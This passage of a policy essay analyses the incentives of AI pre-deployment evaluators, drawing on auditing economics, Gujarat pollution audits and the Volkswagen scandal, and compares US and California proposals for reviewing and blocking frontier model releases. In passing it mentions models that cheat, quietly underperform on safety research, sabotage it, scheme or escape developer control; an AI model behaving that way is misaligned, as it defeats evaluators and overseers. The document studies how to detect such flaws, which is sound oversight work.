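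Now suppose two advocates search one side each, and each earns a bonus only if her side wins. An advocate can't win without searching, and if she searches she wins 24% of the time ($0.4\times0.6$). A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to motivate her, and the decision-maker pays 2 on average for both advocates, which is what their work costs. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would make the neutral investigator search both sides. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that can reward the information itself and also finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

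An AI evaluator is in the position of a neutral investigator when a developer asks it to look both for dangerous capabilities and for evidence that the safeguards contain them. If it finds both, the launch probably goes ahead, and the evaluator has done twice the work without changing the outcome. The developer already has strong reasons to collect evidence in favour of release, but nobody in the process has an equally strong reason to collect evidence against it.

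The theory is harder to apply than this suggests, because it relies on paying people according to what is decided. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) points out that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit to such payments in advance. A developer would be unlikely to agree to pay an evaluator more if a launch is cancelled.

Partisans may also hide evidence. A team that earns a bonus for proving a model dangerous has no reason to mention that its best attack needed a password no criminal would have. The system works only if the developer can discover this and point it out. Neutral investigators can also gain by hiding evidence for one side if they have found evidence on both sides and earn a bonus only when the decision changes.

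### Burden of proof and discovery

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposing parties. He concluded that hearing the parties works better, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party more likely to have the evidence, and hold that party's silence against it. An earlier version with the same title (1997) adds that improvements in an interested party's information bring increasing returns, unlike improvements in the arbitrator's own information.

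The developer knows most about a model, which is an argument for making it prove that the model is safe enough. An official who hears nothing about biological weapons would then assume that the model might help build them. But silence is much less informative if the developer may never have run the test, as Dye showed with a model of silent managers. A burden of proof therefore works best alongside a duty to test.

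Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither system is always better. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence each side can produce, while an idealised neutral investigator averages all the evidence. Since one alarming transcript can prove that a model has a capability but not how often it misbehaves, partisan searches seem better suited to finding capabilities than to measuring propensities.

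American civil lawsuits give each side access to evidence as well as a motive to search it. Through a process called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying, used discovery to obtain more than 100,000 pages of DuPont's records. In 2001 he sent regulators much of what he had learned about PFOA, a chemical whose risks the company had known about for decades. An official with a general duty to supervise chemicals would probably not have read all those pages, but Bilott's client had a case that depended on what was in them.

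An AI evaluator with access but a weak motive to search may find less than a lawyer would through legal discovery. Discovery has drawbacks of its own, though. It usually comes after the harm, while a pre-deployment duty is supposed to find the danger earlier. The farmer's cattle were already dead when his lawyer got the documents. Discovery is also expensive, and a company can overwhelm an opponent with irrelevant documents.

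### Who pays evaluators and who lets them back in

Developers choose most of the people who evaluate their models before release, and can decide not to invite them again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told a reporter that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

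This can matter even to an evaluator that takes no money. Suppose finding the flaw is worth 25 to the evaluator in reputation and sense of purpose, but embarrasses the developer and reduces the value of the evaluator's expected future access by 10. The net gain is 15, as in the earlier example. Without the fear of exclusion, the evaluator would search for nine weeks instead of four and find the flaw 60% of the time instead of 33%.

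METR has acknowledged this pressure, writing that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for its embedded evaluators directly (CNBC, 2026), while a different part of Anthropic works with Accenture to sell AI tools to businesses. NPR noted that the press releases announcing the evaluation partnership didn't mention this. Accounting firms have had the same conflict. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, and Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts.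 Anthropic agrees that its arrangement isn't ideal. It said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Funding for evaluators is becoming less scarce. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But it had fewer than 50 full-time staff, and trained people are harder to find quickly than funding. When staff are scarce, each week spent on one model delays work on the next. If that delay raises the cost of a week in the example from 1 to 1.2, the evaluator searches for about two weeks instead of four.

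People also move between developers and the organisations that scrutinise them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. Singer and colleagues wrote a report on California's AI law. One of them has since joined Anthropic, an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the state office that receives incident reports. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. But someone who has helped train a frontier model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be, so banning such moves would deprive evaluators of some of that knowledge.

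None of this proves that evaluators have been lenient. Bauer-Kahan's account is second-hand, and an evaluator who stopped searching early would leave little trace. Better evidence comes from an industry where researchers could check the auditors' work.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules required auditors to have scientific qualifications, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban them for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

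Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee of 45,000 rupees covered the cost of the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

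In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements, which in the search model corresponds to not searching at all.

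Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two. So the new rules changed how firms behaved, and didn't just attract more honest ones.

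The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. A high fee without repeat readings would still allow bribes, and repeat readings without random assignment would still give auditors a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. They also found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

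An AI evaluator can follow every standard procedure and still miss a flaw because it didn't think of the right attack, whereas a pollution auditor who follows the standard procedure gets a reading and then only has to report it honestly. Rules that produce honest reports may therefore not produce an inventive search. Repeat tests are more informative for AI, however, because a saved checkpoint stays the same, while pollution can change in ten days. If a second team finds a flaw in the same checkpoint, that shows the first team missed it.

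### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. All three models had passed the official laboratory test. The group hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, and wasn't looking for fraud.

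The engineers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The results appeared in 2014, and regulators pressed Volkswagen to explain them for more than a year. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected the official test and ran the full emissions controls only then. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

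The search model would not have predicted that these engineers would make the discovery. They had a small contract and no reward for finding a fault, while Volkswagen's competitors had much more to gain. But the engineers used a test that the software hadn't been written to recognise, and they needed only a few drives to find the fault. A new method can make up for a weak motive by shortening the search.

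The engineers also didn't depend on Volkswagen. They could get its cars without asking the company, and it couldn't threaten to exclude them from testing next year's models. Researchers can buy access to an AI model after its release, though the developer can close their accounts. Before release they need the developer's permission, so a pre-deployment duty has to give evaluators the independence the engineers had.

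### Testing the remedies

The search model makes it possible to compare some of the remedies. In each row of the table, the model has one flaw.

| Situation | Value of a find | Weeks of search | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator in the original example | 15 | 4 | 33% |
| The same evaluator with only four working days | 15 | 0.8 | 8% |
| No loss of future access after an embarrassing find | 25 | 9 | 60% |
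| Better access doubles the speed of the search | 15 | 5.5 | 67% |
| A planted flaw adds a reward of 85 | 100 | 23 | 90% |
| Adversary | 100 | 23 | 90% |

**Random assignment and pooled payment** remove the developer's power to reward lenient evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares today's arrangement to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. The main difficulty is the shortage of AI evaluators. If only two organisations can properly test for biological weapons skills, choosing between them at random doesn't achieve much, and random assignment across specialities would send cyber experts to judge virology. A pool also needs a manager whom the developers don't control, or evaluators will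 worry about offending all of them.

Repeating some evaluations would give evaluators a reason to search harder, but only if the penalty for missing a flaw were large. Suppose a second team repeats one evaluation in five and finds the flaw 90% of the time. An evaluator that misses the flaw then has an 18% chance of being caught. Raising the value of finding it from 15 to 100 weeks of a team's work would require a penalty of about 470 weeks, or nine years. Only exclusion from the market is likely to hurt that much. The second team also has to search for 23 weeks, which is much more expensive than repeating a pollution reading.

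A cheaper option is to give several evaluators the same access and publish their results side by side. In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators called for multiple groups to have access. If two evaluators each searched for four weeks and didn't try the same things, at least one of them would find the flaw 56% of the time. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", which could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

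**Planted flaws** look like the most promising way to pay evaluators for effort. Under a regulator's supervision, the developer trains a harmless hidden flaw into the test version of a model, and the evaluator earns a bonus for finding it. If planted and natural flaws are equally hard to find, the evaluator searches for both at once. In the example, a bonus of 85 makes the evaluator search as long as the adversary, even though the regulator doesn't know whether a natural flaw exists. American airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens to keep staff alert.

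The scheme fails if evaluators learn what planted flaws look like and search only for those. The people who plant the flaws would need to vary them constantly, and they can't plant a kind of flaw that nobody has imagined. The developer would also have to keep the planted flaws secret from its employees, some of whom may talk to the evaluator every day.

Bounties reward anyone who finds a natural flaw. They attract more people than a contract does, and the sponsor pays only for success. But a searcher may doubt that there is anything to find. If only one model in ten has the flaw, the bounty has to be about ten times as large to motivate the same search as when the flaw is certain to exist. Current bounties are modest. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got past its biological safeguards on every question in a set. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that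 bought undisclosed software flaws, advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. The two prizes are for different things, but a skilled attacker choosing between them would notice the difference in pay.

**A paid opposing team** would apply Dewatripont and Tirole's idea most directly. The developer would file its case for release, and the team would earn a bonus for each important claim that it could disprove to a technical referee. Beniers and colleagues identified an advantage of having one side go first. When two advocates search at the same time, one may become discouraged because the other has already found something, and keeping both at work takes extra pay. If the second advocate starts after the first has finished, the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward based on what the first found. This would slow the decision,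 and developers would certainly complain. The bonus would depend on the referee's verdict on a claim, not on whether the launch goes ahead, so the team would have no direct interest in stopping it.

Legal protection for researchers would help people like the engineers in West Virginia. Someone who tests a model for dangerous behaviour may break the developer's terms of use, and perhaps laws against hacking. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith researchers who follow established good practice. This costs taxpayers almost nothing, but it mainly helps after release, because independent researchers need access to a model to test it.

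**Liability** would make evaluators pay for careless work. As with developers, it works only if the evaluator can pay, and a non-profit with $71 million couldn't cover the damages from a disaster. Good evaluators who fear a ruinous lawsuit might also leave the field or write reports so full of caveats that they're useless. Modest liability for lying about which tests they ran would be easier to defend than liability for missing a flaw, since even the adversary in the example misses the flaw one time in ten.

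### California's two laws

California has started to regulate evaluators with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The first, SB 813, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until the start of 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest. The scheme is voluntary, according to a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. No developer has to hire a designated organisation, or have an audit at all, to release a model.

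The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and then bans unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier drafts also required them to wait 12 months after an audit, but the final summary of the law doesn't include that rule, so an auditor could apparently seek a job with the company as soon as the audit ends. The ban on unregistered work may also not apply to many evaluators. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an evaluation that only tests a model's hacking skills may not be covered.

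Under both SB 813 and the Illinois audit law, developers still choose and pay their evaluators. SB 813 lets an organisation accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results, but the company can still hire someone else next time if it dislikes the results. Gujarat's old audit system also had qualified auditors and the threat of a ban, but its market rate was too low to pay for honest work.

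Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle the case. That gives developers a reason to hire an auditor. It might also make a lenient auditor more valuable to them, unless the agency is quick to suspend lenient ones.

The laws met little resistance from the leading developers. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. BSA, a software trade association, was more critical of SB 813. It argued that designating verifiers too early could favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field matures, and that lawmakers should first decide where independent verification is necessary. The concern about methods is reasonable, because an evaluator that runs only an approved list of tests is easier to outwit than an attacker who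 isn't limited to one.

Newsom also assembled an expert group, due to report in November 2026, to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the developers of the most powerful systems and set standards for an adequate audit. Embedding would give evaluators more time and speed up the search. But Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they become deeply involved in a client's interests, and evaluators who shared an office with a developer for a year would probably become that involved. Regular rotation would reduce the problem, though each newcomer would need weeks to learn the company's systems.

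A legal duty to hire evaluators could also make them less useful. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for evaluators to win support inside the company for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent testing for show. Both could be right, since a legal requirement may get some testing from companies that would otherwise do none, while companies that would have done a lot may do only what the law requires.

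### Mission, access and false alarms

The evaluator's $V$ of 15 is the weakest part of the argument. Many evaluators joined the field because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some could earn much more at a developer. Someone who believes that a flaw could kill thousands of people may value finding it far more than a thief would value exploiting it. Finding a serious flaw can also improve an evaluator's reputation. METR's published work on models that cheat and AISI's on simulated attacks give little sign that either organisation prefers not to look for flaws.

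Adversaries also have narrow interests. A criminal wants flaws that make money, so he won't spend 23 weeks checking whether a model quietly does worse work on safety research. Evaluators probably search harder for dangers like that.

But a mission doesn't fully solve the problem. An evaluator that cares about next year's models has a legitimate reason to avoid a quarrel with the developer that would end its access to them. Evaluators build their reputations mostly on striking discoveries, and almost nobody learns about a flaw they missed but would have found with another month's work. A mission also affects where evaluators look, so a team that worries mainly about scheming may spend too little time looking for a dull software flaw that does more damage.

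Evaluators can make up for searching less if they have better access than the attacker. An attacker has to work around the filters, while an evaluator may be able to test without them and ask the company's staff for help. In the search model, an evaluator with $V=15$ matches the adversary's 90% if its access lets it search about 6.7 times as fast, and three and a half weeks would then be enough. An evaluator who can only send queries has no such advantage, and neither does one competing with an attacker who has stolen the weights.

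The gap would also narrow if searching became cheaper for everyone, for example because AI agents did much of the work. If a week of searching cost half as much for both sides, the evaluator's chance of finding the flaw would rise from 33% to 67%, while the adversary's would rise only from 90% to 95%. However, the lower cost would also tempt people who hadn't searched before because they had less to gain.

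Larger rewards for finding faults also reward people for claiming faults that don't exist. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty scheme after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. A sponsor can fairly easily reject a false claim about a working exploit by asking for a demonstration, but a claim that a model is secretly deceptive is much harder to check. In AISI's exercise with planted flaws, the testers flagged all three harmless models even without a bonus for finding flaws.

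Evaluators who earn a bonus for alarming findings would probably raise more false alarms, and each one could delay a harmless model and make officials less willing to believe the next warning. The Gujarat trial avoided this by paying auditors for accuracy rather than for bad news. A similar scheme for AI could pay evaluators to distinguish test models with planted flaws from clean ones. They would lose money for raising a false alarm as well as for missing a flaw.

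## What happens after the evaluator reports

Suppose an evaluator correctly finds, ten days before a planned launch, that a new model can break into ordinary hospital networks. The evaluator reports this promptly, but the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. What happens next depends on who receives the report, whether they can stop the launch, and who bears the burden of proof. Timing also matters, because some proposals would let the developer go ahead if the official review is late.

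Laws in force mostly let the developer decide what to do after the evaluator reports, although the European Commission can order a recall. In 2026, two AI companies and several members of Congress proposed U.S. rules that would change this.

### The proposals

In early June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed requiring CAISI, the federal testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would be able to recommend changes but not block a model's release. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reproduces much of the blueprint and comments on it clause by clause.

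About a week later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which sets out several ways for a government to block a dangerous model or restrict one already on the market. In October the company showed a few congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the Commerce Department would license private verifiers to assess the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would send models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release.

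| Proposal | Who receives the finding | Who can stop a release | If the review is late | Who has to make the case | When a changed model returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, which must publish it | Nobody | The developer can release | Nobody, since there is no block | Above thresholds still to be set |
| Anthropic's framework | A government agency and the public | The agency or a court, depending on the option | No deadline; giving the evaluator too little time is a violation | The agency, but missing evidence can be enough | When it is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards |
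| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | No fixed review before release | The department | Evaluations are periodic |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary | No fixed review before release | The Secretary | New public report after a "substantial modification" |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, which does the review | The NSA, through its recommendations | The developer can release after 30 days, or 60 with an extension | The developer must generally carry out the recommendations first | After a substantial modification |

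### Advice and vetoes

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could advise the developer in the hospital example to fix the model before launch. The developer could launch anyway if it published the finding and explained its response. Khan describes the arrangement as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She thinks it could work for most risks but not for catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

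An evaluator's advice can still change a release. A hospital chain would hesitate to buy a model if a federal agency announced that the model could break into hospital computer systems, and a victim's lawyers would use the announcement in court. This pressure is weaker when the people at risk aren't customers, and the announcement might even help criminals.

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA's advice more force. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to provide the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But the review would cover only serious cyber threats and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If an evaluator found that a model sabotaged safety research, the NSA would have no obvious reason to hold the model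 back.

The FRONTIER Act would create the strongest power to stop a model. A licensed verifier that determined a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Keeping a model off the market for a year would take a provisional order and four final orders, if they ran without a gap.

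Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day, one violation could cost about 18% of daily revenue for each day it continued.

But the bill wouldn't make developers wait for a verdict before launch. Verifiers would assess developers continuously and could demand records at any time, so whether a verifier discovered the hospital problem before launch would depend partly on luck. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, also criticizes the bill for never requiring anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

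Anthropic's October draft has a similar gap, because its evaluators would assess companies and models periodically. CNA, citing Politico, reports that evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. If an evaluator discovered the hospital problem in the first week of a six-week assessment, the 72 hours might not start until the sixth week. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

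Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, compared this to the way courts deal with urgent chemical or workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Both accept that a court should review the decision, but they disagree about whether customers should be able to use the model during the review. For a danger that could spread within hours, taking the model down first seems better. A time limit like the FRONTIER Act's 45 days would reduce the harm from a mistaken takedown.

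### When the review runs late

Suppose an agency can run four 30-day reviews at once and receives six models on the same day. Two of the models have to wait 30 days for their reviews to start. The law can treat a late review as permission to release, give the agency an extension, or forbid release until the review is finished.

| What lateness means | One busy month | Six models every month |
|---|---|---|
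| Permission | Four models reviewed; two released on day 30 without a review | Two of every six released without a review, or 24 a year |
| A 30-day extension, then permission | All six reviewed; two wait 60 days | From the third month's models on, two of every six released without a review, and all six wait 60 days |
| Refusal until the review is done | All six reviewed; two wait 60 days | No model released without a review, but the queue grows by two a month |

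An extension works well for a single busy month, but if the agency is permanently short of staff, the queue builds up. With four review teams and six new models a month, two models are left over from the first month and take two of the four places in the second. Four of the second month's models are then left over and take every place in the third. From then on, each model waits 30 days before any team is free, and then only four of every six can be reviewed. The extension then results in as many unreviewed releases each month as immediate permission would, and developers wait twice as long.

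After a year under a rule of refusal, the agency would have received 72 models and reviewed 48, leaving 24 waiting. A model submitted at that point would need at least seven months to get through review and might well be obsolete by then.

OpenAI's blueprint follows the first rule and the American AI Security Act follows the second. Khan objects that OpenAI's version constrains developers least when CAISI is most overloaded. She suggests either increasing the agency's funding in line with the number of models or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. Until 2016, American chemicals law had a rule similar to the first, under which a company could start manufacturing if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within 90 days.

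The rule also affects how people behave before the deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a developer that expects a bad review has a reason to submit its model when the agency is busiest and to delay providing a version without safeguards. If it counts as refusal, officials have little reason to hurry, and one who fears being blamed for a disaster can keep asking for more tests. A law could treat delays differently depending on who causes them. It could pause the deadline while the agency waits for the developer to provide access, and let the developer release the model to a limited group of customers when the agency itself is late.

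With six review teams instead of four, the agency in the example would finish every review in 30 days, and the choice of rule would hardly matter. Shorter reviews would also clear the queue, since four teams taking 20 days per review can handle six models a month. But 30 calendar days contain only about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 often necessary under the evaluators' voluntary standard. The agency could also screen all six models for three days each, which would use 18 of the month's 120 team-days and leave enough time for full reviews of the three most worrying models.

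CAISI has little money for any of this. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants it raised to at least $100 million. If CAISI spent its whole budget on 48 reviews a year, it would have about $310,000 for each, less than the $355,000 cost of running 500 attempts at each of the UK institute's 71 shorter cyber tasks. Khan thinks expert staff would be harder to afford than computing power, because CAISI has to compete with AI companies' salaries.

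### Who has to prove what

Suppose experts who have read all the evidence on the hospital model think there is a 20% chance that it could cause a catastrophe. The model goes on sale if the government has to prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not, but not if the developer has to prove that the chance is below 5%. Tests for dangerous behaviour often leave this much doubt, so the outcome may depend more often on the burden of proof than on the evidence.

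Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can ask for a quick administrative hearing, where the government bears the burden of justifying the Secretary's order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge from the start. Some critics thought the draft set this burden too high. Cimino replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power is open to abuse, but agreed that the standard can't be so high that nobody uses the power.

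To issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the government must also prove an *imminent* catastrophic risk, which the bill defines only as "a present or impending" one. A verifier instead assesses whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model with expected benefits of $2 billion and a 3% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would fail that test, because its expected loss is $3 billion. The Secretary could argue that the 3% risk exists today, and the developer could answer that no disaster is impending. Until a court settled the question, it would be unclear whether the Secretary could stop a model that a verifier had found unacceptably dangerous.

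Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification, welcomed the bill but asked for a change that would let the government make companies close known gaps early instead of waiting until a catastrophe is imminent.

One option in Anthropic's June framework is a better answer. An agency could act if the developer hadn't published the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the company's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. In the hospital example, the agency might be able to prove in an afternoon that the evaluator had only four days and never received a version without safeguards, while proving that the model was dangerous could take months.

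The framework's remedies are weaker than the grounds for using them. The agency could seek fines and could stop the developer from releasing further models until it had corrected the violation, but it could restrict a model already on the market only in extreme cases. One suggested limit on the agency's discretion also goes rather far, because it would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. If intelligence officers had classified evidence of a danger the evaluator had missed, the agency would have to wait for someone else to find that danger.

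The October draft seems to drop the procedural grounds for blocking. As CNA describes it, the government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents the leading labs had recently disclosed did that much damage. Cimino said it was probably time to revisit the threshold. He also noted that, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic had added a provision letting courts halt a developer's internal use of a model, which even Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

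### When a changed model has to come back

Developers update their models constantly, so a review is soon out of date. But the agency would not have time to fully review every update. Suppose five developers each release two new models and ten updates a year. A 30-day review of each of the 60 releases would take 1,800 team-days, but four teams working every day of the year have only 1,460. Full reviews of the ten new models and five-day checks of the 50 updates would take 550.

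OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds but defers setting them. The company wants to protect "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing models in small steps and learning from how people use them.

Anthropic's more specific framework would require a developer to publish a new system card for a general release if the model was materially more capable, in any listed area of risk, than every model the developer had deployed before. The developer would also have to publish one if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The second condition matters because removing a filter can make a model more dangerous to the public without further training.

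Comparing each update only with the one before it leaves a loophole. Suppose a 5-point rise on a hacking test counts as material and a developer releases ten updates, each 3 points better than the last. The score would rise from 20% to 50% without any update requiring a new report. Anthropic's proposed risk reports, due at least every six months, would pick up some of this drift. A simpler solution would be to compare each update with the last version that had a full review. The second update would then be 6 points above that version and trigger another review.

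The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in deployment that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as publishing the model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a new feature. This definition could cover changes that a capability comparison would miss, such as letting customers' agents run for ten times as long. But it is circular, because somebody first has to decide that a new assessment is necessary. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria, and each large developer would describe its own process for applying them.

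### The case for compulsory review

The best argument for a formal process is that the government has already restricted access to AI models without one. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

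Sexton says the order came after another company, which had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, called government officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. In his view, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order, and the government never explained what had changed when it gave Fable 5 back. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were reacting to the model or to the company. A published standard that applied to every developer would at least let a court check which it was.

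The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both bar other federal bodies from halting a model by their own methods, but the bans may have gaps. The act's ban covers restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, and Cimino said Anthropic's draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. A future administration could probably still issue an order like the one in June by citing a different reason.

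Sexton also compares AI to cars, medicines and nuclear energy. The comparison with medicines works better than the one with cars, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't wait for approval. Another advantage of a compulsory review is that it would delay every developer, removing the risk that one that volunteers for a month of testing loses customers to a rival that doesn't. Gottheimer, quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, denied that his bill was about "stifling innovation" and said it would help the country "win the race the right way".

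### Delay and small developers

If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, a 30-day review costs its developer up to $300 million in revenue. The public also loses, because a security company that could have used the model to find flaws in its customers' software has to wait while attackers keep using the tools they already have. Sexton recommends giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, which would recover some of this benefit. He also acknowledges that developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

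A developer could shorten the delay by submitting a late checkpoint while training finishes, but the evaluators would need a few more days at the end to check whether anything had changed.

Khan compares the cost of evaluations and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. The burden depends on who has to pay and where the threshold is. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic's framework would cover a company that trains models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

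Both thresholds would exempt ordinary start-ups, but the FRONTIER Act's threshold might also exempt an unusually dangerous one. A laboratory that raised $12 billion from investors, spent it all on training and had sold almost nothing would not need a verifier, however capable its model was. The bill would let officials raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic points out that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover models trained with less computation.

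### Capture and weak measurement

Regulatory capture means an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop some of its most important measures with the developers, partly from data the developers supply. Khan thinks this gives companies more lasting influence than the wording of the law does, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say.

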